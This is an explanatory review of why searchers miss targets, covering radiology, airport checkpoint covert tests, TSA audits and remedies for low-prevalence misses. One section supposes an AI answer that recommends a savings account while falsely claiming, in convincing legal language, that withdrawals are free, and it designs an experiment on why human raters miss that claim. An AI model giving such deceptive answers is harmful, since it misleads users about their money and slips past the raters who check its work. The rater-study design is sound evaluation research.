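Some experiments have found no satisfaction of search. In one by Clark, Cain and colleagues (2010), people looked for tools and bottles that were easy to tell apart from the other objects. They were no less accurate when a display contained both a tool and a bottle than when it contained only one of them. This suggests the effect is weaker when people can recognise targets with little effort, or when the targets look very different from one another. The second possibility is hard to reconcile with the baggage experiments, where people missed more second targets when they looked different from the first.

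The way researchers calculate the effect can also exaggerate it. In a study of bone X-rays with several abnormalities, radiologists detected about 78% of first findings but only about 40% of second and third ones. At least part of this gap would exist even if finding one abnormality didn't affect finding the next, because people tend to find the easiest one first.

To see how this bias works, suppose 100 images each contain an obvious target and a faint one. In 50 images the faint target is in a good position and people always find it, 20 times before the obvious one. In the other 50 it is in a bad position and people find it only 10 times, always after the obvious one. They therefore find 60% of the faint targets, and we assume they would find the same 60% if the obvious targets were not there. But a researcher who counts only the images where people found the obvious target first will leave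 out 20 easy cases. In the remaining 80 images people found 40 faint targets, or 50%, so the researcher will see a drop of ten percentage points that finding the obvious target did not cause.

Adamo and colleagues compared several methods on the same data. One that counts only such images gave an effect of 1.63 standard deviations, and one that corrects for the bias gave 0.95. Hollingworth and colleagues applied the same correction to their own results. It predicted that people without medical training would find 55.4% of the faint faces after a conspicuous one if finding the first did not make the second harder to find, but they found 46.2%. Satisfaction of search therefore seems to be real, though smaller than some earlier estimates.

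### A gorilla in a lung scan

In satisfaction of search, the person is looking for both targets, whereas in inattentional blindness nobody has told them to look for the thing they miss. In the best-known demonstration of inattentional blindness, an experiment by Simons and Chabris, people watched a ball game so closely that many failed to notice an actor in a gorilla suit walking through it.

*Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes how Drew, Võ and Wolfe adapted this experiment for radiologists in 2013. They asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for lung nodules in five CT scans. The scans had 100 to 500 images each and an average of ten nodules. In the last scan, a picture of a gorilla, 48 times as large as the average nodule, faded in and out over five images, close to a nodule.

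Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report the gorilla. With so few participants, the 95% confidence interval for this share runs from about 64% to 93%. The radiologists spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained the gorilla. Eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 who did not report it had looked straight at it.

The gorilla's appearance may have made it easier to miss. It was large, irregular and black, while the nodules were small, round and white. Wolfe suggests that looking for one kind of thing guides attention away from things that look very different. A radiologist who has learned to dismiss dark areas when searching for white spots would probably dismiss a dark gorilla too.

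How often radiologists miss a gorilla also doesn't show how often they miss diseases, because they have no medical reason to look for a gorilla and missing one harms no patient. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five radiology papers on the subject. Some used irrelevant objects such as a cartoon gorilla, while others used findings that would matter to a patient.

In a 2021 experiment on inattentional blindness, Williams and colleagues asked 50 radiologists to look for lung nodules in chest CT scans. The last scan also showed a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across and enlarged lymph nodes. The mass was not reported by 66% of the radiologists, and the lymph nodes were not reported by 30%. The researchers then asked another 30 radiologists to check the scans for a broader range of abnormalities. Only 3% missed the mass, and 10% missed the lymph nodes. More experienced radiologists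 were no less likely to miss these abnormalities.

This comparison helps separate inattentional blindness from the low-prevalence effect. The gorilla was outside the radiologists' task, and none of them had ever seen one in a lung scan, so the 2013 experiment alone cannot show whether the task or the rarity mattered more. In the 2021 experiment, the breast mass was equally rare for both groups, which differed mainly in what the researchers had asked them to look for. The broader request may also have made the radiologists expect more abnormalities, but the drop from 66% to 3% is much larger than the usual effect of prevalence.

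### Abnormalities outside the main task

The line between a target and an unexpected object is less clear in clinical practice than in experiments. An incidental finding is a significant abnormality that is not the main reason for the scan. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* notes that radiologists train to detect such findings and are usually expected to report them. A nodule is the main target when a doctor suspects lung cancer, but an incidental finding when the doctor suspects pneumonia.

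Radiologists may miss incidental findings partly because "anything else that might matter" is a vague target. *How did I miss that?* tested this by having people search for specific objects and for any member of certain categories at the same time. In one experiment they missed 4% of the specific targets and 35% of the category targets. They knew they were supposed to find both, so a narrow instruction cannot explain the difference. Satisfaction of search doesn't explain it either, because people missed the category targets about as often whether or not the display also contained a specific target.

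*The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms* also found that people missed category targets more often and that finding one target did not make them less accurate with the next. It uses the second result to distinguish the two kinds of miss. Satisfaction of search is the cause if people miss a target more often when another is present, but if they miss it just as often when it is alone, the cause must lie in the target or the task.

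### One missed claim with three possible causes

Suppose a rater scores AI answers for helpfulness, and one answer recommends a savings account. The answer gets the bank's founding year wrong and also falsely claims, in convincing legal language, that withdrawals are free. The rater notices the wrong year, takes off a point and approves the answer without questioning the claim about withdrawals.

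The rater may have missed the deceptive claim because almost none of the answers they see contain one. They may have found the wrong year and felt they had finished checking. Or they may have been thinking only about whether the answer was helpful, as instructed. A single miss would look the same in all three cases. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would need to give the answer to many raters and change one thing at a time.

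| Possible cause | What the experimenter changes | What stays the same | Result that would support this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity | Half of the answers in the batch contain a deceptive claim, instead of one in a hundred | The answer, including the wrong year, and the instruction | Raters miss the claim less often |
| First find | The answer gives the correct year | The deceptive claim, the batch and the instruction | Raters miss the claim less often |
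| Narrow instruction | Raters must say whether anything in the answer is false or misleading | The answer, including the wrong year, and the batch | Raters miss the claim less often |

If 80% of raters missed the claim in the original version, correcting the year might lower this to 77%, making deceptive claims common to 65%, and changing the instruction to 20%. The narrow instruction would then be the main cause. The causes could also depend on one another. The wrong year might matter only when deceptive claims are rare, because raters who expect more of them would keep checking. To detect this, the experimenter would have to test all eight combinations of the three changes.

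If the wrong year comes after the deceptive claim and the rater reads the answer once from beginning to end, finding the year cannot have caused the rater to miss the claim. So if raters miss the claim just as often when the wrong year is in the last sentence as when it is in the first, satisfaction of search is an unlikely explanation. A wrong year at the beginning might even help raters catch the claim by making them suspicious of the rest of the answer.

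If the changed instruction includes the word "misleading", raters may assume that misleading answers are common, which would make rarity seem less important than it is. To reduce this problem, the experimenter should tell every rater how many answers contain a deceptive claim. The experimenter should also count how often raters object to true claims, because raters who object to everything would catch the deceptive claim without being any better at recognising it.

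Some raters may notice the false claim but not report it because they think their job is only to score helpfulness. Asking raters afterwards whether they saw anything untrue would help identify these cases. Their silence would still let the deceptive answer through, but it would not be inattentional blindness, and a clearer instruction might be enough to prevent it.

Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, tested physicians for inattentional blindness by asking them to interpret four written radiology reports, one of which contained something unexpected. The unexpected item was a medical finding in the wrong place for some physicians and a quotation from the television series *Doctor Who* for others. A similar experiment with raters could compare a deceptive claim with an equally false but irrelevant sentence, to test whether raters overlook anything outside their task or only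 things that sound as if they belong.

The experiment should also include a version in which deceptive claims are common, the year is correct and raters are asked about false statements. If most raters still miss the claim about withdrawals, none of the three causes can be the main one. In that case, the raters probably don't know enough about the bank's terms to recognise that the claim is false.

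## What covert tests at airport checkpoints measure

In a covert test, an undercover investigator tries to carry a mock threat through a working airport checkpoint. In 2015, ABC News reported that US checkpoints had failed about 95% of such tests. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) sets this figure beside laboratory miss rates. Airport screeners may miss threats partly because threats are rare, but the covert tests are poor evidence for this, because a mock bomb can get through a checkpoint for several reasons, just as a false claim can get past a rater for several reasons.

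### The 2015 and 2017 results

The Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran the tests. This office audits the department's agencies, including the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for screening at about 450 US airports. TSA classifies the detailed results as Secret, so public information about them comes from officials' general statements and from numbers that unnamed people gave reporters.

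The 95% figure came from unnamed officials who had been briefed on the results. They said that mock threats had got through in 67 of 70 trials, as reported in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015). Two years later, ABC News reported on another round of tests in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017). A source familiar with the classified report said that screeners, equipment or procedures had failed more than half the time. When ABC News asked whether the failure rate was 80%, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark." The same source called this an improvement on 2015.

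Officials have confirmed that the results were bad but have not confirmed the numbers. In September 2015, Inspector General John Roth told a Senate subcommittee that the results were "disappointing and troubling". In *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings*, Roth (2015) said the failures lay in technology, TSA's procedures and human error, and that the results were consistent across all eight airports tested. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2017) named the same three sources of weakness in a public summary of the later round. Bumgardner (2019), a senior official in the same office, said in the testimony *Identifying, Resolving, and Preventing Vulnerabilities in TSA's Security Operations* that this round covered 20 airports.

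| Report | Officials on record | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | Eight airports; poor results everywhere; failures in technology, procedures and human error | Mock threats got through in 67 of 70 trials |
| September 2017 | 20 airports; weaknesses in screener performance, equipment and procedures | A failure rate of roughly 80%, better than in 2015 |

The leaked account of the 2015 tests conflicts with the testimony on some details. ABC News described specialist "Red Teams" at dozens of airports, whereas Roth said that auditors with no special knowledge or training tested eight airports. Roth was in charge of the tests and is the better source on how they worked. The discrepancies do not show that 67 of 70 is wrong, but the figure is second-hand and appeared more than three months before the final report.

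The two leaked rates are also weak evidence of how much security improved, because nobody has published the number of trials in 2017 or said whether the mock threats were as hard to detect as those in 2015.

### From 67 failures to a claim about rarity

To conclude from the 2015 tests that rarity causes misses, we would need to accept four premises:

1. About 95% of the mock threats got through.
2. They got through because screeners missed them.
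3. Screeners hardly ever encounter a real threat.
4. Screeners would have missed far fewer of the same items if threats had been common.

The 95% failure rate may well be about right. If the leaked count is exact, 70 trials give a 95% confidence interval from about 88% to 98.5%. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat greater, because this calculation treats the trials as independent. Several took place at each airport, where a badly adjusted machine or a local habit could have caused more than one failure. The interval also applies only to attempts like the auditors', not to everything passengers might carry.

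The argument's first mistake is to assume that screeners missed the items. Roth said that the tests examined the checkpoint as a whole and that auditors found "layers of security simply missing". According to *Frustrated Travelers* (Roth, 2016), the tests evaluated the software in body scanners as well as the screeners. This software automatically searches for suspicious objects and marks their location on a generic outline of a body. If it marks nothing, the screener has no image of the passenger to search. Checkpoints also use pat-downs, which are searches by touch, and none of the experiments described above on the low-prevalence effect tested them.

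A simple calculation shows why the overall failure rate says so little about the screeners. Let m be the share of mock threats that the equipment and procedures bring to a screener's attention, and h the share of those that the screener stops. The checkpoint then fails in a share of tests equal to

1 − mh

The leaked failure rate of 67 in 70, or 95.7%, fits m = 0.05 and h = 0.86 just as well as m = 0.86 and h = 0.05. In the first case, the equipment and procedures bring up only 5% of the items, so even perfect screeners would reduce the failure rate only to 95%. In the second, they bring up 86%, and screeners who stopped half of those would reduce the rate to 57%. Rarity could therefore explain a large part of the failures in the second case but hardly any in the first.

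Real bombs are rare at checkpoints. Even with the fictional ones that software adds to X-ray images, threats are rare enough that a low-prevalence effect is likely.

The most serious problem is that nobody ran the same tests with common threats. The low-prevalence effect is the difference between the miss rates for rare and common threats, and the covert tests provide at most the first. If half the passengers had carried mock threats and the checkpoints had still missed 95% of them, there would be no low-prevalence effect, whereas a 50% miss rate would mean a very large one. The experiment with newly trained screeners described earlier did compare two prevalences, though with simulated bags.

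The auditors also chose what to carry and how to carry it. If they chose items that are hard to detect, checkpoints would miss many of them no matter how common such items were. Volunteers in the 2007 baggage experiment missed one weapon in five even when weapons were common, and nobody had chosen those weapons to be hard to find.

Covert tests also produce no false alarm rate, because every tester carries a threat. Their results, like the airport records that Meuter and Lacherez analysed, therefore cannot show whether screeners were unable to recognise the threats or unwilling to flag them.

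The size of the failure rate also doesn't show that rarity caused the failures. The rate is about twice the miss rate for rare weapons in the same baggage experiment, which suggests that something else contributed. But a very strict criterion could in principle produce a failure rate nearly as high, as the earlier calculations for an ideal observer showed, and so could poor equipment.

Bumgardner told Congress in 2019 that people often contribute to security weaknesses through "complacency or failing to think critically". This is the best official support for an explanation based on expectations, since screeners who never find a bomb might well become complacent. But it was the auditors' general judgment about several rounds of testing, including some of doors and access badges, and not a measurement of the effect of screeners' expectations. "Complacency" could also describe a screener whose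 mind wandered or who skipped a step to keep the queue moving. Bumgardner also blamed vague procedures and the limits of the technology.

Rarity may still have contributed to the failures, and the experiments with professional screeners make this plausible, but the covert tests cannot show what share of the failures it accounts for.

### What a checkpoint's own statistics leave out

Covert tests are much better evidence about security than about psychology. Screeners can count the weapons they find, but not the ones they miss. If they find 100 guns in a year, passengers may have carried 105 or 1,000. In a covert test, investigators know about every item because they brought it themselves.

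The number of fictional threats shown in X-ray images is also known, but those records cover only one person's response at one machine. They don't show whether a body scanner failed to mark an object or staff skipped a required check. A covert test can detect these failures because the mock threat has to go through the same screening as a real one.

Because the auditors choose their items and methods, the tests are hard to interpret as evidence about prevalence. But that freedom makes the tests useful for judging security against an attacker, who would also look for the weakest part of the system. A checkpoint that stops nearly all the forbidden items ordinary passengers carry could still fail to stop someone who has thought about how to get through.

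People disagree about how closely the testers resemble attackers. In 2013, John Pistole, then the head of TSA, told Congress that the agency's own undercover testers were like "super terrorists" because they knew the protocols exactly. Fishel and colleagues quoted this remark in their report on the 2015 tests. This objection applies less to tests by auditors without special training, who would presumably be worse at beating a checkpoint than a well-prepared attacker.

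A 95% failure rate at the checkpoint does not mean 95% of attacks would succeed, because an attacker must also obtain a working weapon and get past other defences, such as intelligence work, dogs and air marshals. TSA counts 20 layers of security in all. But Roth warned against relying too much on intelligence to identify attackers in advance, because the authorities had not known about 17 of the 19 hijackers of September 11, 2001.

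### Audits of TSA's own tests

TSA also runs its own covert tests, in much larger numbers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, examined them in *Aviation Security* (2019). GAO calculated detection rates for 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and about 3,600 from the first half of 2018. The rates are classified, but the public version of the report explains why many were unreliable.

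TSA staff at airports ran some of the tests, and travelling teams from headquarters repeated the same scenarios to check the results. The two groups' detection rates should have been similar if they tested screeners in the same way, and for checked baggage they were. At checkpoints, the airports' own tests showed higher detection rates than the headquarters tests in all three half-years, by more than TSA's standard for reliable results allowed. A contractor had found a similar gap in 2015.

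One likely reason is that screeners knew about the tests. At one airport, GAO investigators saw the official in charge of testing standing at the checkpoint during the tests, and learned that this was routine. At another, a screener told them staff often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. The mock threats also varied in difficulty because about 80 local teams assembled them partly from materials they bought themselves.

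The gap between the two sets of results is a poor substitute for the missing comparison between low and high prevalence, even though someone who knows that a test is under way expects to find a threat. A screener who recognises the test bag knows where the threat is and hardly needs to search for it, which is very different from knowing that half of all bags contain a weapon.

Every quarter, TSA also reported the airports' higher rates to the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending, as a measure of how well screeners performed.

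TSA's records of why screeners failed had problems too. After each failure, testers had to choose one of three causes:

- The screener did not know what to do.
- The screener performed a procedure incorrectly.
- The screener did not treat a procedure as important enough.

When GAO's investigators watched headquarters teams record the causes of failures, the teams chose the same one of three options in most cases. They said they chose it by default after ruling out the other two. GAO could not publish which cause it was. Even if the teams had chosen carefully, none of the three options would clearly identify a screener who followed the procedure but missed a threat because they did not expect one.

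A separate TSA office, Inspection, used better methods. It chose airports at random, tested several checkpoints at once so that warnings could not spread, and reported its findings with confidence intervals. It ran 280 tests of one scenario, four times as many as in the leaked 2015 results, so the confidence interval for a similar failure rate would be about half as wide.

Inspection's testers also recorded details such as whether the X-ray screener stopped the belt to look at the bag. This could help distinguish screeners who never examined a bag from those who examined it and let it through, much as eye tracking does in the laboratory.

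### Slow repairs and a new kind of test

TSA was often slow to fix the weaknesses that covert tests found. In June 2016, 21 of the 22 corrective actions TSA drew up after the 2015 tests were still open, although Roth was satisfied with the agency's response. By June 2019, TSA had completed only one of the eight recommendations from the 2017 round. The Inspection office had also submitted nine weaknesses to a new process for fixing them, but by September 2018 TSA had formally resolved none of them. TSA sometimes took up to seven months to decide which office should begin the work.

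TSA updated its screener training in response to covert tests and reports of new threats, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2020). It also carried out all nine recommendations GAO had made in 2019, including those to set deadlines for dealing with weaknesses and to clarify the rules for recording the causes of failures.

TSA concluded that the covert test results from its airport and headquarters teams were too unreliable to judge performance across the country. In March 2020, it introduced a replacement called Index Testing. Specially trained teams carry standardised items through a nationally representative sample of airports, so that TSA can track the detection rate for the same kind of threat over time.

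Standardised items remove one obstacle to measuring the effect of prevalence at a real checkpoint. Researchers could in principle send the same mock threats through some lanes often and others rarely, and compare the share that gets through, but screeners would soon notice if many passengers were carrying mock bombs. Inspection's managers found that they had no reliable way to keep news of a test from reaching other checkpoints once staff at one knew about it.

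### Secrecy around the latest tests

The Inspector General issued a report on another round of covert tests on 1 November 2025. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes letters in which Inspector General Joseph Cuffari complained about how DHS had handled the report. The department had classified a key finding as Top Secret and limited access to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership, so TSA could not discuss the problem with the auditors even though it was responsible for fixing it.

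Kristi Noem, then Homeland Security Secretary, had testified that all of the report's recommendations were already in place. In a memo of 4 March 2026, Cuffari wrote that the Inspector General's office had received no evidence of this. The recommendations were still officially "open and unresolved".

The dispute is over a policy introduced in 2025 that lets passengers keep their shoes on. The investigators questioned whether the screening technology was good enough for the change. If it was not, threats could get through because the technology was inadequate for the new policy, even if screeners were fully alert and expected to find a threat.

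TSA's shoes-on policy was still in dispute in November 2026. Price (2026) reported in *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing 'very concerning'* that Markwayne Mullin, Noem's successor, told a House hearing that TSA had never put travellers at risk. No failure rate from the latest tests appears to be public as of late 2026, so the most recent figure is still roughly 80%, which came from an unnamed source in 2017.

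## Attempts to reduce misses of rare targets

Bombs and cancers are rare, but airports and hospitals can change how often people see a target, what they ask people to decide, and who or what does the searching. Psychologists have tested each kind of change, mostly with volunteers, to see if it reduces misses. Many of the remedies failed, and several that reduced misses also increased false alarms.

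### Slower answers, second searchers and decoys

Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tried several remedies in their 2007 baggage study. One was "speeding tickets", warnings for answering too quickly, which made people slower but no more accurate. Forcing people to wait before answering did not remove the effect of target rarity either, according to Godwin (2009), a thesis on airport X-ray screening.

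The 2007 study also tested whether a second searcher would find what the first had missed. If two people each miss 40% of targets at random, both will miss the same target only 16% of the time. But when pairs of volunteers searched the same images separately, partners tended to miss the same weapons. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes the pair as doing no better than its better member.

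However, Kunar and other researchers found in 2021 that double reading, in which two people check every case, did reduce misses at low prevalence. A second reader helps more when misses are more random. In the Boston mammography study, each cancer missed in the clinic was found by at least one radiologist in the laboratory, so a second reader might have caught many of them. A second reader would help less with a gun lying at an angle that makes it hard for anyone to recognise.

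Another remedy was to add a common target to the search, so that people would find something more often. This worked only when the common target belonged to the same category as the rare one. People who were looking for any tool found a rare tool more often if another tool appeared frequently. But adding a water bottle to 44% of bags did not help people detect a gun that appeared in 1% of them.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists other attempts that failed. Researchers used eye trackers to show people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at, but people searched no more thoroughly. Splitting each display into two halves, shown one after the other, did not help either. In *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, Miyazaki (2015) filmed people in the hope that being watched would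 make them readier to report a target. The filmed participants found more targets overall, but rarity increased their misses by as much as it did without filming.

### Bursts of frequent targets

The most successful remedy in the 2007 study was to interrupt the search with short bursts in which targets were common. People first practised on 300 bags, half of which contained a weapon. They then searched 1,000 bags at 2% prevalence without feedback. Among these, the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 bags at 50% prevalence, with feedback after each answer.

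People's miss rate was no higher for rare weapons than for common ones. But their false alarms rose and d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts had only made people more willing to flag a bag. This trade-off could still be worthwhile for an airport that considers a miss much worse than an unnecessary bag search.

Later studies of cytologists and newly trained airport screeners found that bursts also increased d′. Chen and Howe suggest that this happens only in tasks where rarity had lowered d′. Practice may also have contributed to the screeners' increase.

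The benefit also fades. In Scientific American, Wolfe compares the burst to a booster shot that protects people "at least for a while", and Chen and Howe say the benefit lasts for a few dozen cases. An employer would therefore have to repeat the bursts often. In the 2007 experiment, the bursts added 400 bags to every 1,000, or 40% more work.

### Planted cases spread through the work

Becker and colleagues tested whether planted cases work as well when they are scattered among the real ones. Scattering them would avoid taking searchers away from real work for long periods, and supervisors could use the results to notice when a searcher's performance drops.

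In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in displays of 12 letters. Each student searched 250 real displays at 10% prevalence with no planted cases, and another 250 with 50 planted cases added. For 52 students, the planted cases came in one burst halfway through, and half of them contained a T. For the other 50, the planted cases appeared at random points and all contained a T. After each of these cases, a red circle marked the T for three seconds.

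People found more of the real targets when the researchers added planted cases, and the two arrangements helped about equally. People also took longer to answer "absent", averaging 2.99 seconds compared with 2.76. False alarm rates stayed below 2.2% in every condition and did not reliably change.

This looks better than the 2007 result, in which more hits came with more false alarms, but perhaps only because the task produced few false alarms to begin with. People rarely mistake an L for a T once they look at it. If a searcher who finds 69% of targets with a 1% false alarm rate became slightly more lenient and found 74%, the false alarm rate would rise only to about 1.5% by the standard equations. An experiment could easily miss such a small increase. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that they could not calculate d′ or the criterion because false alarms were so rare, and that harder tasks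 might give a different result.

### Planted targets have to resemble real ones

In practice, people usually search for several kinds of target, and nobody can plant all of them. In a second experiment, 160 people looked for a T and an O at the same time, among Ls and Qs. Each target appeared in 10% of the real displays. The researchers added 50 planted cases and varied how many contained each target.

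The table shows how much people improved at finding a letter in the real displays. The gain is the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of people's improvements.

| Share of planted cases that contained the letter | Gain in detecting that letter |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.16 (could be chance) |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.82 |

People who saw only planted Ts became better at finding Ts but not Os, even though they searched longer before answering "absent". This agrees with the earlier finding that the water bottle did not help people find guns.

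The planted target does not have to be an exact copy, since the guns and knives in the 2007 bursts were different from those in the real bags. The letters T and O also have almost nothing in common, so the experiment was a severe test. Becker and colleagues think a varied set of planted guns, knives and bombs might help people find weapons in general, but they have not tested this. If the benefit is as narrow as it was with letters, planted cases will help least with a threat that nobody thought to plant.

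### Where people look after seeing planted cases

To find out why the benefit was so specific, Becker and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 people as they searched displays of 24 items. One letter appeared in 80% of the planted cases and the other in 20%. People found 75.6% of the real targets with the planted cases, up from 68.0% without them.

Most of the improvement came from a drop in the share of targets that people missed because they never looked at them, from 17.8% to 12.5%. The share that people looked at but failed to report did not reliably change, which suggests that they were no more willing to call an object a target once they were looking at it.

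They also did not search more of the display. Before correctly answering "absent", they looked at about 17 of the 24 items whether or not the block included planted cases. But planted cases changed the order in which they looked. If most planted cases contained an O, for example, they favored the similar-looking Qs for about the first 12 looks. They also found the letter they had often seen in planted cases after looking at fewer items.

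Planted cases therefore seem to help mainly by directing people's eyes to objects that resemble the planted target. The evidence that this helped people find one letter more than the other is weaker here than in the second experiment, because people found more of both letters and the difference between the two gains could be due to chance. Longer searches may also help in some tasks, since people took longer to answer "absent" in all three experiments without eye tracking.

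If planted cases work mainly by guiding where people look, they may help less in tasks that do not depend on picking out objects by shape or colour, especially if the difficult part is judging what people have already seen. They could still remind people that targets exist.

### Feedback or a higher prevalence

Planted cases both raise the share of displays with a target and give people feedback. In a fourth experiment, Becker and colleagues separated these two effects by giving feedback on planted cases to only some of the 81 participants. For the others, nothing distinguished a planted case from a real one.

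Detection rose from 68.7% to 74.4%, averaged over both groups. It rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter that appeared in most of the planted cases. The rise for the other letter, from 66.9% to 69.9%, was smaller and could be due to chance. The improvement did not reliably depend on feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted cases work mainly by making people think targets are more common.

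For the group without feedback, the planted cases really did make targets more common, raising overall prevalence from 20% to 40%. The frequently planted letter rose from 10% of displays to 27.5%, while the other letter rose only from 10% to 12.5%. The larger gain for the frequently planted letter is what we would expect if people respond to how often they see each kind of target.

Feedback may still help. People who received it found 75.1% of the targets, compared with 68.0% for those who did not. But these averages include the displays searched without planted cases, on which nobody received feedback, so the groups may have differed for other reasons. People without feedback missed about 30% of the planted targets, and a target that someone never notices can't make targets seem more common. Becker and colleagues therefore recommend feedback, especially after a missed planted case.

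This is consistent with the earlier evidence that feedback on every answer makes the low-prevalence effect worse. Such feedback mostly confirms correct "absent" answers and keeps reminding people how rare targets are, whereas feedback on a planted case always shows them a target.

If planted cases reduce misses by raising prevalence, they can add a lot of work. For example, if ten of 1,000 real cases contain a target, raising the overall prevalence from 1% to 25% would take 320 planted cases with a target. Raising it to 50% would take 980, almost doubling the number of cases to check. All four experiments started from at least 10% prevalence, so none of them shows how much a few planted cases would help when real targets are extremely rare.

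### Threat Image Projection

Airports already plant targets using Threat Image Projection (TIP), the software that produces the fictional threats mentioned earlier. A screener who flags one immediately sees a message that the threat was fictional. Many countries require airports to use TIP, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

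The software adds far less work than a separate set of planted bags because it alters images of bags that screeners already have to inspect. Airports use it mainly to train and assess staff. In the United States, a screener whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

TIP might also reduce the low-prevalence effect directly. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that had adopted the system compared with those that had not. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. But the airports that adopted TIP may have differed in other ways, so better training or closer supervision could explain any improvement.

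The fictional threats are themselves rare, appearing in around 2% of bags according to Godwin. They may keep screeners from becoming even more reluctant to report a threat, but they are unlikely to remove the effect, since 2% was also the low-prevalence condition in the 2007 baggage study.

Riz à Porta and colleagues also found that some TIP images look unrealistic, because they have visual flaws or show the threat in an implausible place. Screeners might learn to notice the flaws instead of the threats, and so score well on fictional threats without getting better at finding real ones. If planted targets work by directing people's eyes to similar-looking objects, as the letter experiments suggest, unrealistic targets may direct them to the wrong objects.

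How well TIP works could depend on which images it shows, how often and when. US rules restrict access to TIP performance data, so outside researchers can't easily find out whether airports have tried to optimise these settings.

### Catch trials against double reading

Some planted cases take time that people could spend on other checks. Chen and Howe compared two ways of using the same readers in breast screening. In Victoria, Australia, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third decides if they disagree. If only one person read each mammogram, the time saved could go to catch trials, which are planted cases that always contain a target.

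The experiments used volunteers, who in the first experiment looked for a faint T on a noisy background. A T appeared in 4% of the real images, and an L, representing a harmless growth, appeared in another 4%. For single readers, the catch trials raised the overall prevalence to 44%. The researchers told them about the catch trials because a clinic could not hide so many planted cases from radiologists.

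Single reading with catch trials probably produced more hits than double reading (odds of about 9 to 1) and more false alarms (odds of 6 to 1). The odds that it increased d′ were only about 3 to 1. A second experiment replaced the letters with pale discs whose fuzzy or sharp edges imitated malignant and benign tumours. Hits and false alarms again rose, and d′ stayed about the same. Chen and Howe decided not to recommend a clinical trial.

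Each condition had only 13 or 14 initial readers, so the experiments could have missed a modest difference in d′. The final decision rules also differed: with catch trials, an image that the first reader flagged counted as positive if either of two reviewers agreed, whereas with double reading, an image that only one reader flagged went to a single reviewer. The extra reviewer would tend to increase both hits and false alarms, even if the catch trials had no effect on the first reader.

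Readers looked at the same number of images with and without catch trials, but in the first experiment they took 22.8 seconds to answer "absent" with them and 13.5 seconds without. A clinic that adopted the new method might therefore need more of its radiologists' time.

The study did not include single readers working without catch trials, so it can't show how much, if at all, catch trials help a lone reader. It does suggest that a clinic with two readers would gain little by replacing one of them with catch trials.

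### Asking which item most resembles the target

Taylor and colleagues reported in 2022 that a change of instruction eliminated the low-prevalence effect. They asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether the display contained one. When a target was present, people picked it frequently, and just as often when targets were rare as when they were common.

Requiring people to choose an item in every display makes sense if they miss rare targets because they set a strict criterion for reporting one or give up searching too early. They can't answer "absent", and they don't need to decide how much evidence is enough. But they also pick something in every display without a target, so airport staff would have to open every bag.

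In 2025, Gillies and Kosovicheva tried to solve this problem by adding a second step. After choosing the most similar item, people said whether it was the target. The low-prevalence effect returned in this yes/no decision.

The first step does not raise the prevalence of weapons in the second. If 100 of 10,000 bags contain a weapon and people select one object from each bag, at most 100 of the 10,000 selected objects are weapons, so the prevalence is still no more than 1%. People now know where to look, but they have as much reason as before to expect a harmless object.

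The first step could still be useful if it led to something other than another yes/no judgment, such as a quick chemical test of the chosen object. It would also be useful if searchers rated how closely that object resembled the target, because staff could then examine the highest-rated cases first. Both arrangements still need a cut-off, but an organisation could set it deliberately instead of leaving it to each searcher's expectations.

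### Rewards and false feedback

The formula for the ideal criterion suggests that an employer could offset the rarity of targets by rewarding hits more or penalizing misses more. Experiments support this in principle. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023), people looked for several targets, some of which appeared less often than others. They were slower to find the rarer targets and missed more of them, but rewards reduced this effect. Kang et al. (2024) reported that rewards also make people search longer before giving up.

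The incentive needed can be large, like the 99-to-1 weighting calculated earlier for 1% prevalence. An employer also can't reward people for finding targets or penalise them for missing any unless it knows where the targets are. In practice, this means paying people for their results on planted cases, and they may then learn to look for signs that a case was planted.

Researchers have also changed people's criterion by misleading them about their mistakes. In a 2012 experiment, Schwark and colleagues told people that some of their correct "absent" answers had been misses. People became more willing to report a target and found more of the rare ones. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota exaggerated people's misses in summaries given after each block of a mammogram task. According to Caruso and colleagues, this false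 feedback reversed the usual effect and made people too willing to report a cancer.

These experiments are good evidence that beliefs about prevalence and mistakes affect the criterion, but they are a poor model for a workplace, because staff who discovered that their employer had invented misses would have reason to distrust all later feedback, even when it was accurate. Telling staff about their real misses on planted cases gives a similar warning without inventing any.

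### Choosing people who miss fewer rare targets

An employer could also select people who are good at finding rare targets. In 2017, Peltier and Becker gave 141 people tests of visual memory, vigilance, control of attention and personality, along with searches for common and rare targets. Together, the results accounted for more than half of the variation in how well people found rare targets. People who found more of the rare targets also tended to search longer, so the tests may identify people who are slow to give up.

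Part of this relation's strength comes from including performance at high prevalence among the predictors, since people who are good at one search are usually good at another. The participants were also volunteers. Professional screeners and radiologists have already been selected and trained, so their performance may differ less from person to person, which would leave less variation for the tests to predict.

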